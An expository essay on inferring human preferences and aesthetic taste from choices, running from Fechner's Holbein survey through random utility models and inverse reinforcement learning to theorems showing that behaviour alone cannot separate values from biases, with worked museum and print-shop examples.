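# Inferring Human Preferences and Aesthetic Taste from Choices

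## How a choice can be evidence of a preference

Nobody can observe a preference directly, so economists, psychologists and AI researchers infer what people value from what they choose. Economists work out what consumers want from what they buy, psychologists ask volunteers to pick between two pictures, and AI companies pay people to compare the outputs of their systems and then train the systems on the answers. The inference is uncertain because choices also have other causes, such as error, habit, the wording of the question and chance. Taste in art is especially hard to infer because no outside fact shows that a person who picked one painting over another made a mistake.

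In 1871, Gustav Theodor Fechner, the German physicist and psychologist who pioneered the experimental study of beauty, tried to collect exhibition visitors' choices between two paintings. An exhibition in Dresden was showing two versions of Hans Holbein the Younger's Madonna with the family of Jakob Meyer side by side for the first time, while scholars argued over which one Holbein had painted. Fechner put a book nearby and invited visitors to write down their verdict. *Artists versus art historians?* (Bader, 2018) reports that only 113 of 11,842 visitors did so, and that most of them wrote about which picture was authentic. Fechner had wanted to ask only the aesthetic question, but only about a third of the entries were usable for it, according to Hübner in *Gustav Theodor Fechner, the Holbein Controversy, and the Birth of Empirical Aesthetics*. Hübner reran the survey with modern methods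 and got partly similar results.

Even a clear entry in favour of the Dresden version would have been hard to interpret. The visitor may have enjoyed it more, mistaken it for the real Holbein (it is a copy that Bartholomäus Sarburgh painted in the 1630s), or deferred to its fame, since Germans had long ranked it with Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*. In *The Holbein exhibition of 1871*, Bader (2018) also infers from the reviews that the Dresden version hung on the left and the Darmstadt version on the right. Any habit of favouring the left-hand picture would therefore have looked like admiration for the Dresden one.

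A choice is an action, such as pointing, writing or buying. A preference is a state of mind in which a person values one option over another, and it may or may not show in what the person picks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, which means that it always belongs to someone and always compares one thing with another.

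Liking a work doesn't require comparing it with another, but preferring it does. A visitor can like two paintings of the Madonna, or neither, and still prefer one, perhaps because it would suit the hallway. An aesthetic judgement is a verdict that something is beautiful, well made or good as art, and people can judge a work this way without liking it. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Aesthetics* reports that ratings of pleasure, liking and beauty are so similar that researchers can barely tell them apart.

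A choice also doesn't show which feature of the object the person valued. Participants in an experiment by Fechner most often chose the rectangle with the proportions of the golden section, about 1 to 1.618. Fechner distrusted the result because he suspected that people were responding partly to the rectangle's resemblance to envelopes and books.

### Revealed preference

Economists once assumed that people pursue pleasure and that preferring one thing to another means getting more pleasure from it, but nobody could measure pleasure. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone. In the simplest version of this approach, called revealed preference, X counts as at least as good as Y for a person who ever picks X from a set that also contains Y.

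Such a definition gives a usable ranking only if the choices are consistent. The best-known consistency requirement is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, a person who picks X when Y is available must not pick Y and leave X when choosing from another set that contains both. An observer can check this without asking anyone about their feelings.

The rule also fails when nobody has done anything foolish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who wants an apple but politely takes nothing, because the apple is the last piece of fruit in the basket. Had there been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. Her choices break the rule even though her wants and her manners have stayed the same. This happens because the observer lists the option only as "apple" and leaves out that it is the last piece of fruit.

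Beliefs cause a similar difficulty. A visitor who picks the Dresden Madonna believing it is the original may care mostly about owning or admiring originals, and would switch after learning it is a copy. The choice reflects both a belief and a preference, so an observer who gets the belief wrong will get the preference wrong too.

Economists and philosophers still disagree about what a preference is. Behaviourists hold that the word only redescribes patterns of choice, though most economists never fully accepted Samuelson's version of this view. Mentalists hold that a preference is something real that helps to cause the choice. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) defends the mentalist view, comparing mental states to electrons and electromagnetic fields, which nobody observes directly either. For the study of taste, this view has one clear advantage: it allows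 for mistaken choices. If preferences were only patterns of choice, nobody could pick the painting they liked less, and it would make no sense to ask whether habit or a misleading label had led them to do so.

### Value plus a random term

People are also less consistent than the weak axiom requires. Someone offered the same two snacks on ten different days will often pick one on some days and the other on the rest. Economists and psychologists account for this variation by adding chance to their models. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed value for the person, and at the moment of choice a random amount raises or lowers that value by a different amount for each option. The person picks the option with the higher total. They therefore pick the option with the higher fixed value most of the time, and more often when the difference in fixed value is larger.

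How often depends on the shape of the randomness. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the methods that economists and AI researchers use to infer preferences, go through the most common case. They assume that the random amounts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The arithmetic then works out neatly into what economists call the logit formula. With only two options it is the Bradley–Terry model:

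P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v(A) − v(B)) / σ))

Here v(A) and v(B) are the values of the two options, exp is the exponential function, and σ, the noise scale, measures how large the random amounts tend to be.

If painting A is worth 3 to the visitor, painting B is worth 2, and σ is 1, then the gap is 1 and the visitor picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73% of the time. The probability of picking the better-liked painting rises to about 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3, but never reaches 100%. With no gap, the visitor picks each painting 50% of the time.

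An observer can use the formula in reverse to estimate the gap between the two paintings' values. If the visitor picked A in 73% of many trials, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. The gap is the natural logarithm of 2.7, which is about 1. The values themselves can't be determined from the choices, because adding 5 to both would leave the odds the same. A record of picks between two paintings therefore can't show whether the visitor loves both or dislikes both.

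The noise scale σ also can't be inferred from choices alone. Only the gap divided by σ enters the formula, so a gap of 1 with a noise scale of 1 produces the same choice probabilities as a gap of 10 with a noise scale of 10. Researchers usually set σ to 1, and so measure value in units of noise. This doesn't affect predictions of the same person's choices under the same conditions, but it matters a good deal when comparing people. If one visitor picks A 73% of the time and another 95% of the time, the second may care about the difference roughly three times as much, or may care equally but choose with a third as much noise.

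Researchers also disagree about what the random term represents. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain, the chooser knows the random amounts and takes them into account, but the observer can't see them. Someone who usually prefers A but picks B on a gloomy afternoon has chosen correctly for that afternoon and got what they wanted. Some AI researchers instead treat the term as error, so picking B was a mistake and the person didn't get what they wanted. Both interpretations use the same formula for a single choice, so counting how often someone picks each of two paintings can't show which is right.

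### What a 73% majority can mean

Most datasets pool the answers of many people, often with one answer from each, so the same percentage can have more than one explanation. Suppose that 100 visitors each choose once and 73 of them pick A. They may all be alike, each mildly preferring A and picking it with a probability of 73%. Or 73 of them might pick A every time and the other 27 might pick B every time. In that case, a museum that hung only A would always disappoint the 27 who firmly prefer B.

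For a single pair of paintings, we can tell these crowds apart only by having the same people choose more than once. If we ask all 100 people in the uniform crowd again, about 20 of the 27 who picked B will now pick A, and about 20 of the 73 who picked A will switch to B, so the total for A stays at about 73 even though about 40 people change their answer. In the divided crowd, nobody changes their answer. Mixtures fall in between, such as a crowd where 46 people always pick A and the other 54 pick A or B with equal probability.

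| The crowd | Pick A in either round | Give the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A with a 73% chance | 73% | 61% |
| 46% always pick A, 54% toss a coin | 73% | 73% |
| 73% always pick A, 27% always pick B | 73% | 100% |

These figures assume that people answer afresh the second time. People who remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent will look more decided than they are.

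In *Is Complexity the Problem?*, an economics study, Si (2026) starts from this ambiguity, using the example of a 60% majority, and notes that researchers can rarely collect enough repeated choices from each person for every pair of options. Si uses a snack experiment to show how badly pooled data can mislead. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. If these figures had come from one typical person whose choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, the first two gaps would add up, and KitKat would have beaten Fruit Snacks about 88% of the time.

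One explanation is that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, so people choose between them almost at random even when the values differ a lot. Another, which fits just as well, is that people have different tastes and choose with no randomness at all. Si gives an example of such a group that reproduces every figure: 58% rank the snacks KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks; 23% rank them Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's; 16% rank them Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat; and 3% rank them KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's. Across the whole snack experiment, and in a second one on judging how alike images look, differences between people explained the pooled choices better than difficulty of comparison did.

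Comparisons across several pairs can still rule out some explanations. Suppose that 90% of a crowd pick A over B, 90% pick B over C, but only 60% pick A over C. If everyone had a fixed ranking, at least 80% would place A above B and B above C, and all of them would pick A over C. Fixed rankings therefore can't produce the 60% result. Si proves that it is still impossible if each person chooses with some randomness, as long as that randomness depends only on the values of the two options. Some of these people must find A and C hard to compare. Pooled data can therefore rule out explanations in this way without repetition, but only when the pattern is extreme.

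### Noise and bias

Noise and bias are often confused, and they are also easiest to define in terms of repeated choices. Noise is variation in a person's choices that follows no pattern and averages out over repetitions. Bias is a systematic influence on choices that does not come from the person's preferences and does not average out.

If a visitor's true rate of picking painting A is 73%, the observed share will typically miss that figure by about 14 percentage points after ten choices and by about 1.4 after a thousand. Collecting more choices is enough to deal with this noise. A second visitor values the two paintings equally but tends to pick whichever hangs on the left, and this habit affects the choice as much as a value gap of 1 would. When A is on the left, this visitor also picks A 73% of the time. A thousand repetitions of that arrangement will make the observer very sure of the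 73% and just as sure, wrongly, that the visitor prefers A.

The observer can expose this habit by swapping the paintings halfway through, and the share for A will drop to 27%. This works because the observer already suspected that the left-hand position mattered and could switch which painting was there. A painting's fame is harder to change. If a visitor picks the Dresden Madonna because everyone admires it, that influence is as steady as any preference, and it could be a bias or part of what the visitor values. An impossibility theorem in AI research shows that behaviour alone cannot, in general, settle such questions.

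The random term can also include influences that persist from one choice to the next, which are not noise in this sense. The standard models assume that the term is independent across choices, an assumption that Rawat and Rust call restrictive and attribute to computational convenience. If a visitor grew up with a print of one Madonna over the bed, that history may influence every trial. The observer doesn't know about it, and averaging over the visitor's trials won't remove its effect.

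### From single choices to reward functions

Many choices affect which options are available later. A driver who turns off the motorway, for example, gives up some routes and gains others. AI researchers describe how an agent, which can be a person or a machine, behaves in such settings with a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each available action in every situation. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action to represent how much the agent values it. The logit formula from the museum example still applies, but the value of an action now includes the rewards the agent expects to follow from it as well as the immediate one.

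In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the computer finds a good policy by trial and error. Choosing rewards is easy for chess, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but nobody knows quite what numbers to use for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Economists had been doing much the same since the 1980s, calling it dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust show that the leading methods in the two fields use nearly identical mathematics.

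It would be simpler to skip the reward function and copy the policy. Researchers call that imitation learning, and it works well as long as conditions stay the same. When conditions change, a copied policy may be useless, because it records what the person did in the old situation and nothing about why. In one experiment that Rawat and Rust describe, a simulated four-legged ant that had learned by imitation failed completely once the researchers disabled two of its legs. With a reward function inferred from the same kind of demonstrations, the ant could learn a new crawling gait. (The proof that this method finds the right reward covers only narrow conditions, such as actions whose results are certain.)

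Economists estimate preferences for the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so there is little past data on how Danes would behave under a lower tax. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated what car buyers valued and then computed how they would behave under other tax rates. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

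The same argument applies to taste. A program that imitates the museum visitor copies every pattern in the visitor's picks, including the habit of favouring the left-hand picture. A program with an accurate model of what the visitor values could drop that habit and choose well among paintings the visitor has never seen. Standard inverse reinforcement learning does not separate the habit from the visitor's values, because it assumes that people pursue what they value, apart from the random term. Given the visitor's picks and the side each painting hung on, it would infer that the visitor values pictures for hanging on the left.

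## Why behaviour alone does not determine preferences

Behaviour alone can't settle how to separate a person's values from the way they turn those values into choices, however much of it an observer sees. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this. An obvious remedy for the visitor with the left-hand habit is to infer both parts from the picks, so that the habit counts as part of how the visitor chooses and not as something the visitor values. The proof shows that the picks on their own can't determine that split. Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities, one mostly harmless and one that the right data can resolve.

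### Three kinds of ambiguity

Doubling every number in a reward function, or adding 5 to each, usually leaves the same actions best, so behaviour alone can't show which version is right. More data can't remove this ambiguity, but it seldom matters because the options stay in the same order. Adding a number to every reward can change the best action, though, when a task can take a longer or shorter time. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple game in which every step on the way to a goal loses the player 1 point. If we add 2 to the reward for each step, a step earns 1 point instead, and the best plan is never to reach the goal.

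The ambiguity that the right data can cure arises when the observer has seen too few environments. Suppose that a visitor always leaves the lobby by the left-hand door, that the Holbeins hang behind it, and that the visitor looks at them once and moves on. The visitor may value looking at the Holbeins, or may value going through that particular door and care nothing for what is behind it. If a reward one step later counts for 90% as much as a reward now, then 10 points for looking and 9 points for the door lead to the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust give the general rule. If a reward function r fits someone's behaviour, then so does

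r(s, a) + β × (expected value of h(s′)) − h(s)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation, and β is the discount factor, which is 0.9 in the example. The function h can assign any number to each situation. To move the reward from the Holbeins to the door, we set h to 10 for the Holbein room and 0 everywhere else.

When the museum swaps the rooms behind the two doors, the difference starts to matter and shows in what the visitor does. A visitor who values the Holbeins will now go right, while one who values the left door will still go left. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each.

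All this assumes that the observer knows how the visitor turns values into actions. A visitor who still goes left after the swap may love that door, but may also be following a habit or have missed the new sign. Armstrong and Mindermann added this ambiguity, which arises because the observer doesn't know how rational the person is. Watching the person in more environments may not help, because the same rival explanations can fit the behaviour in each one.

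### A person as a planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function represents what the person values, using numbers between −1 and 1. The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's skills, habits and errors.

To set aside any shortage of data, they imagine an observer who already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and so has nothing left to learn by watching. The observer still has to split the person's policy, π, into a planner, p, and a reward function, R. A pair is compatible with the behaviour if feeding R into p gives π, or in symbols, p(R) = π.

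Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy π. A visitor who always picks the Dresden Madonna may therefore love it, hate it or feel nothing about it, because in each case some planner leads to the same picks. Behaviour rules out some planners, but it doesn't rule out any reward function. For example, if the visitor ever picks the right-hand picture, they can't be following the rule "always take the left one", whatever their values.

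This matters to anyone who wants to act on the person's behalf. Regret is the value that someone loses compared with the best they could have got. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result from Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. Suppose a helper must buy the visitor one of two paintings. The worst outcome is to buy a painting worth −1 when the other was worth 1, a regret of 2. A helper who has no idea which painting the visitor values can do no better than toss a coin, and then the expected regret is at worst 1, half of the maximum. The bound concerns the worst case, so a helper may do better, but the visitor's behaviour doesn't guarantee it.

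### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not rule out silly ones, such as a planner that ignores what the person values, because some of these are among the simplest. Preferring simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, does solve this kind of problem in many other inferences. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and we choose a simple one. The most general formal version of Occam's razor measures the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

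They construct three such explanations, which they call degenerate. Suppose a visitor to a shop is choosing prints for a living room. The visitor picks a landscape over a portrait, the portrait over an abstract, and the landscape over the abstract. Then the shop labels the portrait with a famous painter's name, and the visitor picks the portrait over the landscape. Most people would say that the visitor likes the landscape best and that the label swayed the last choice. The table compares this everyday explanation with its reverse and with the three degenerate ones. The last two columns show which print a helper should buy under each explanation.

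| Explanation | What the visitor values | How the visitor chooses | Best buy, no label | Best buy, portrait labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Landscape most, abstract least | Takes the most valued print, but labels interfere | Landscape | Landscape |
| Indifferent | Nothing: every print is worth 0 | Makes these four picks regardless | Either | Either |
| Greedy | In each situation, 1 for the print picked and 0 for the other | Takes the most valued print | Landscape | Portrait |
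| Anti-greedy | In each situation, −1 for the print picked and 0 for the other | Takes the least valued print | Portrait | Landscape |
| Everyday, reversed | Abstract most, landscape least | Takes the least valued print, but labels interfere | Portrait | Portrait |

All five explanations fit the four picks perfectly, but a helper should act differently under each one. The number of picks that count as mistakes ranges from none under the greedy explanation to all four under the anti-greedy one.

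The degenerate explanations are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward function reproduces the behaviour, so the shortest program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The degenerate pairs come very close to this minimum, because each consists of the behaviour plus a line or two of code. The indifferent pair adds "ignore the values". The greedy pair adds "score 1 for whatever the visitor would pick, then take the highest score", and the anti-greedy pair is the same with two minus signs.

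Any explanation of someone's behaviour still fits if we reverse both the preferences it assumes and the way the person acts on them. For example, if a visitor's behaviour fits someone who loves landscapes and chooses fairly well, it also fits someone who hates landscapes and chooses correspondingly badly. The second explanation is about as simple as the first, so favouring simpler explanations does not reliably distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

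### Objections to the argument

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the everyday explanation is the single symbol 0 and every rival takes up pages, and the everyday explanation would then be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and limit their results to languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers, need only short programs. Ordinary programming languages seem to meet this condition, though there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. This objection does little to weaken their results, because whoever designed the special language would already need to know the right explanation, so simplicity would not help to find it.

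Two explanations of nearly equal length can still differ greatly in probability. In the standard way of turning program length into probability, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation that is ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less likely. The theorems allow gaps of this size between an explanation and its reverse, so simplicity could heavily favour one of them. But the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the favoured one is correct, since the gap may depend only on whether the programming language has a shorter command for finding the largest number or the smallest.

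Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. If running time counts as well as length, the indifferent pair still scores well, because it runs as fast as the behaviour itself. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude the three degenerate pairs but allow mixtures, such as a visitor who is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

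Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation people would call reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They call their arguments "mostly qualitative", since a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably solve the whole problem. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of a shopper's behaviour would have to include the strength of the effect for every product.

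In a sense the behaviour already contains that information, so the relevant measure is how much more information we need to specify which part of it is error. People's judgements of error vary. American and Indian participants explained the same actions in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which answers to the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Despite a very long search, nobody has found a simple rule for separating preference from error. This evidence makes the conjecture plausible, though a short rule could still exist. The main conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the everyday explanation were as simple as the degenerate ones, simplicity would give us no reason to choose it over them.

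People infer each other's preferences every day and often agree. If a friend orders the fish, winces and pushes the plate away, everyone at the table concludes that the friend dislikes it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this agreement doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to human observers too, and that these observers must share assumptions that behaviour alone can't supply. They call these assumptions about what counts as a person's error or true preference "normative assumptions". They compare the situation to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

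The reply explains how agreement is possible, but it doesn't show that the shared assumptions are true. It also fits a little awkwardly with their case for complexity, which relies on people disagreeing. Both can be right if people agree about fish and disagree about gambles, but then shared assumptions will help an observer least where they are needed most.

In the print shop, two such assumptions are enough to leave only the everyday explanation. The first, that the visitor usually picks the print they value more, rules out the indifferent, anti-greedy and reversed explanations. The second, that a label doesn't change what a print is worth to the visitor, rules out the greedy one. No number of picks could confirm either assumption. Models of specific human biases, such as those of Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, build in assumptions like these.

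Another approach is to look at more than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting as if he has it. She calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and trust his confident manner. If we could read the procedure she uses to decide, we could see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when that chance is high or low. To do this, we would need to know which parts of her brain represent "cards" and "chance of winning". Evidence from the brain could therefore narrow the possible explanations, but interpreting it also requires assumptions.

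### What researchers can recover under stated assumptions

Economists usually assume that people choose well, then add enough other assumptions for the behaviour to determine the rest. Suppose there are 100 situations with three possible actions in each, and the economist already knows the discount factor and how people expect their actions to turn out. The behaviour gives two independent probabilities per situation, since the three must add up to 100%, so there are 200 known numbers, but the reward function has 300 unknowns. If the economist fixes the reward for one action in every situation, 200 unknowns remain and the behaviour determines all of them. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial fiction in which Lee and colleagues did this by setting the reward for readers who stop reading to 0. The researchers could then estimate what the episodes were worth to readers and simulate different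 prices.

Rawat and Rust warn that fixing a reward in this way is "far from innocuous". If readers find it painful to stop at a cliffhanger, their wish to avoid that pain will appear as enjoyment of the next episode in a model that sets the value of stopping to 0, yet the model will still fit the data perfectly. Anyone can get a perfect fit by using the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward, which is a noisy version of the greedy pair. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the assumption was right, and the error may show only when conditions change. Some predictions about new conditions are the same whichever reward was fixed, so an economist can sometimes answer a practical question without determining the reward function.

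AI researchers mostly use one of three models of behaviour, which Skalse and Abate (2022) define in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Under optimality, the person always takes the best action. Under Boltzmann rationality, the person takes better actions more often, following the logit formula. Under maximal causal entropy, the person seeks reward but also gets a bonus for keeping their actions random. This bonus roughly captures people's reluctance to rely on plans that a single slip would ruin, such as a slightly faster train journey with several tight connections.

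*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) showed that several reward functions can fit infinite data equally well, whether the data are demonstrations or comparisons between courses of action. How much this matters depends on the model and on what the observer wants to do with the result. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) worked this out for all three models. If either of the two noisy models is correct, the observer can rank every possible policy from best to worst for the person, as long as the environment stays the same. If the person always acts optimally, the observer can usually identify only the best policies. For example, if a visitor picks the landscape out of three prints every time, the observer can't tell which of the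 other two the visitor prefers. But if the visitor picks the landscape 70% of the time, the portrait 20% and the abstract 10%, an observer who knows what form the noise takes can infer the whole order.

The guarantees disappear when the observer applies the inferred reward function under new conditions. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance means that acting on one loses little reward as measured by the other. If the consequences of actions or the discount factor change at all, reward functions that fit the original behaviour equally well can be at the maximum distance of 1.

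They also asked what happens when the model of behaviour is wrong, as it always is for real people. The optimality model tolerates no error. The Boltzmann model still ranks all policies correctly if the observer is wrong about how noisy the person's choices are, but not if the observer is wrong about anything else. If the observer only wants to know which policy is best, the Boltzmann model works for any way of choosing in which the person takes the best action more often than any other.

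A mild bias can make this condition fail for weak preferences even when it holds for strong ones. The visitor whose left-hand habit counts for as much as a value gap of 1 still picks a favourite painting on the right 73% of the time if it leads by 2, so the observer identifies it correctly. If the favourite leads by only 0.5, the visitor picks it 38% of the time, and the observer wrongly concludes that the visitor prefers the other painting.

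Skalse and Abate's most discouraging result is that if the observer misjudges the discount factor or the consequences of actions even slightly, no model of the usual kind can guarantee an error below 0.5, which they consider very large. If the record of what the person did is slightly inaccurate, the possible error is even larger. These are worst cases, and for inaccurate records the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent. Someone who picks A 50.1% of the time looks almost the same as someone who picks A 49.9% of the time, but their preferences are opposite. Most people are not that close to indifference about most things, and Skalse and Abate say it would be natural to exclude such cases. The results on the discount factor and the consequences of actions don't depend on near-indifference.

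In much AI training, people watch two short stretches of behaviour and say which they prefer, rather than acting themselves. Inferring their preferences from these answers requires a model of how they judge. Most researchers assume that people add up the rewards within each stretch and tend to prefer the higher total. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far each stretch departs from the best possible behaviour. In one of their examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another scrapes the wall and escapes. The first car has the higher total so far, because only the second has lost points for touching the wall, but the second has less regret.

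Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons based on regret, an observer can always find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Comparisons of total reward don't guarantee this. Suppose a gamble wins 11 points or loses 10, with equal chances, and the safe option gives 0. The gamble is worth taking because it gains half a point on average. If the prize were 9, it would lose half a point on average. But someone who compares totals without noise will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the observer can't tell whether the person should gamble. Someone who judges by regret ranks the decision to gamble above or below the safe option, depending on the prize, so the observer can tell.

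The proof assumes that people judge by regret and can recognise the best behaviour. Knox and colleagues asked people recruited online to compare routes in a simple delivery game. The regret model predicted their answers better than a model based on total reward, and it led to better policies. This supports the regret model for tasks with a clear goal. It is less clear how people judge buying a lottery ticket that happens to win. The researchers suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how they are asked.

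### Why taste is a hard case

Regret requires a standard of good behaviour, and a task with a goal provides one. A driver who sets out for the airport, takes a wrong turn, doubles back and misses the flight has clearly made a mistake. This conclusion also depends on the normative assumption that the driver wanted to catch the flight and wasn't enjoying the detour, but hardly anyone would dispute that assumption. The observer can compare the route with the destination and with quicker available routes.

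When a visitor chooses which of two paintings to look at and nothing further depends on the choice, the best behaviour is to pick the painting the visitor values more, which is what the observer is trying to find out. Knox and colleagues' two models make identical predictions in this case, so the regret model has no advantage.

Later behaviour does not help much either. If the visitor takes the labelled portrait home and removes it from the wall a year later, the purchase may have been a mistake, but the visitor's taste may also have changed, or the visitor may have grown tired of a picture that gave a year of pleasure. People also dispute the assumption about labels that settled the matter in the print shop. Someone who thinks a painter's name has nothing to do with a picture's worth will say the label misled the visitor, while a collector who cares about who painted a picture will say the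 visitor learned something relevant and chose accordingly.

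## Joint projects that model biased choosers, and what their tests found

Even if behaviour alone can't show which choices were errors, an observer can list in advance the errors people tend to make and work out which preferences best explain the behaviour. Researchers at MIT, Oxford and Stanford developed this approach between 2010 and 2018, and groups at Berkeley, Seoul National University and elsewhere have since worked on harder versions of the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to all of this work, because a list of errors is itself a normative assumption. The researchers' tests can show how well a given list works and what happens when it is wrong.

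### From MIT to Oxford and Stanford

The collaboration began with a question about how people infer one another's preferences. In 2010, Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum pointed out in *Learning Structured Preferences* that it often makes no sense to give each object a separate value. Someone choosing between a bicycle frame and a pair of wheels probably wants a bicycle, so the value of the wheels depends on whether they already have a frame. The MIT model therefore gave values to bundles of goods, using three formulas from economics textbooks. In these formulas, A and B are the quantities of the two goods, and α is a weight between 0 and 1.

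| How the goods go together | Value of the bundle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Either will do | αA + (1 − α)B | Two brands of cherry soda |
| Each is useless without the other | The smaller of αA and (1 − α)B | Frames and wheels |
| A mixture is best, but more of either helps | A^α × B^(1−α) | Days on a beach and on a cruise |

The researchers told 480 people about someone who had picked one bundle over another, and asked what that person should pick next. In one story, John had chosen three beach days and four cruise days over four beach days and two cruise days. His next choice was between five days of each and eight beach days with two cruise days. If these were bicycle frames and wheels instead of beach and cruise days, both choices would be between parts for two bicycles and parts for one. John's second holiday choice is harder to predict because the extra beach days are still worth something.

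People's answers depended on how the goods went together, which is good evidence that people consider how goods combine. The formula for goods that need each other fitted best in three of the four stories about such goods, and the formula for interchangeable goods fitted best in all four of its stories. However, the formula for interchangeable goods also fitted two of the three stories about mixtures better than the mixture formula did. Simple rules, such as taking the bundle with the most of the preferred good, predicted the answers about as well as the formulas, so the experiment is weak evidence that people calculate values when they consider how goods combine.

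The MIT model still assumed that the chooser was nearly rational, and Owain Evans's next project, at Oxford, set out to drop that assumption. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of AI, recommended a grant of $227,212 for "Inferring Human Values: Learning 'Ought', not 'Is'" (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Owain Evans*). Evans's *Curriculum Vitae* dates the grant to 2015–2018 and lists Andreas Stuhlmüller, then at Stanford, as the partner. Noah Goodman, also at Stanford, co-wrote the two main papers.

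The plan was to write algorithms that could infer what people want despite their bad planning and impulsiveness, test them on real-world data, and compare the results with people's own judgements about their preferences. The researchers also planned to study whether an AI could learn all of human values this way. The two papers that Kumar lists used invented everyday scenarios rather than real-world data. Evans also led the writing of an interactive online textbook, with help from Daniel Filan and John Salvatier, so that anyone who could program could build and run such models.

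### Temptation or ignorance

In the main paper, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) modelled people who hold false beliefs and people who give in to temptation.

They modeled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, a model from psychology in which a reward loses much of its value over the first short delay and then loses value more slowly. If we divide each reward by 1 plus the delay in days, $100 today (worth 100) beats $110 tomorrow (worth 55), but $110 in 31 days (worth 3.44) beats $100 in 30 days (worth 3.23). Someone who plans to wait for the larger sum will therefore change their mind when the thirtieth day arrives. The researchers call people naive if they don't foresee this change, and sophisticated if they foresee it and plan around it.

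The researchers' example is a gridworld, a map of squares on which a simulated person moves one square at a time. The map has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route towards the café, but it passes one of the doughnut branches and she eats doughnuts instead. Beth makes a detour past the noodle shop and eats at the café.

Temptation could explain both routes. Suppose, for example, that a doughnut is worth 10 to each of them and lunch at the café is worth 24, and that they divide each value by 1 plus the number of steps.

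| Option, seen from the start | Steps away | Value after discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut at the first branch | 3 | 2.5 |
| Doughnut at the second branch | 4 | 2.0 |
| Café by the short route | 7 | 3.0 |
| Café by the detour | 8 | 2.7 |

Alice is naive, so she sets off for the café by the short route. When she is one step from the second branch, the doughnut is worth 10/2, or 5, and the café, still four steps away, is worth 24/5, or 4.8, so she goes in for the doughnut. Beth is sophisticated and knows she would do the same on the short route, so she takes the detour.

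This explanation works only if the values are in a narrow range. If the café were worth less than 20 to Alice, she would have gone straight to the first branch, and if it were worth more than 25, she would have walked past the second. An observer who accepts the explanation learns that Alice prefers the café, though not overwhelmingly. An observer who allows for random error but not temptation has to treat her odd route as a series of mistakes.

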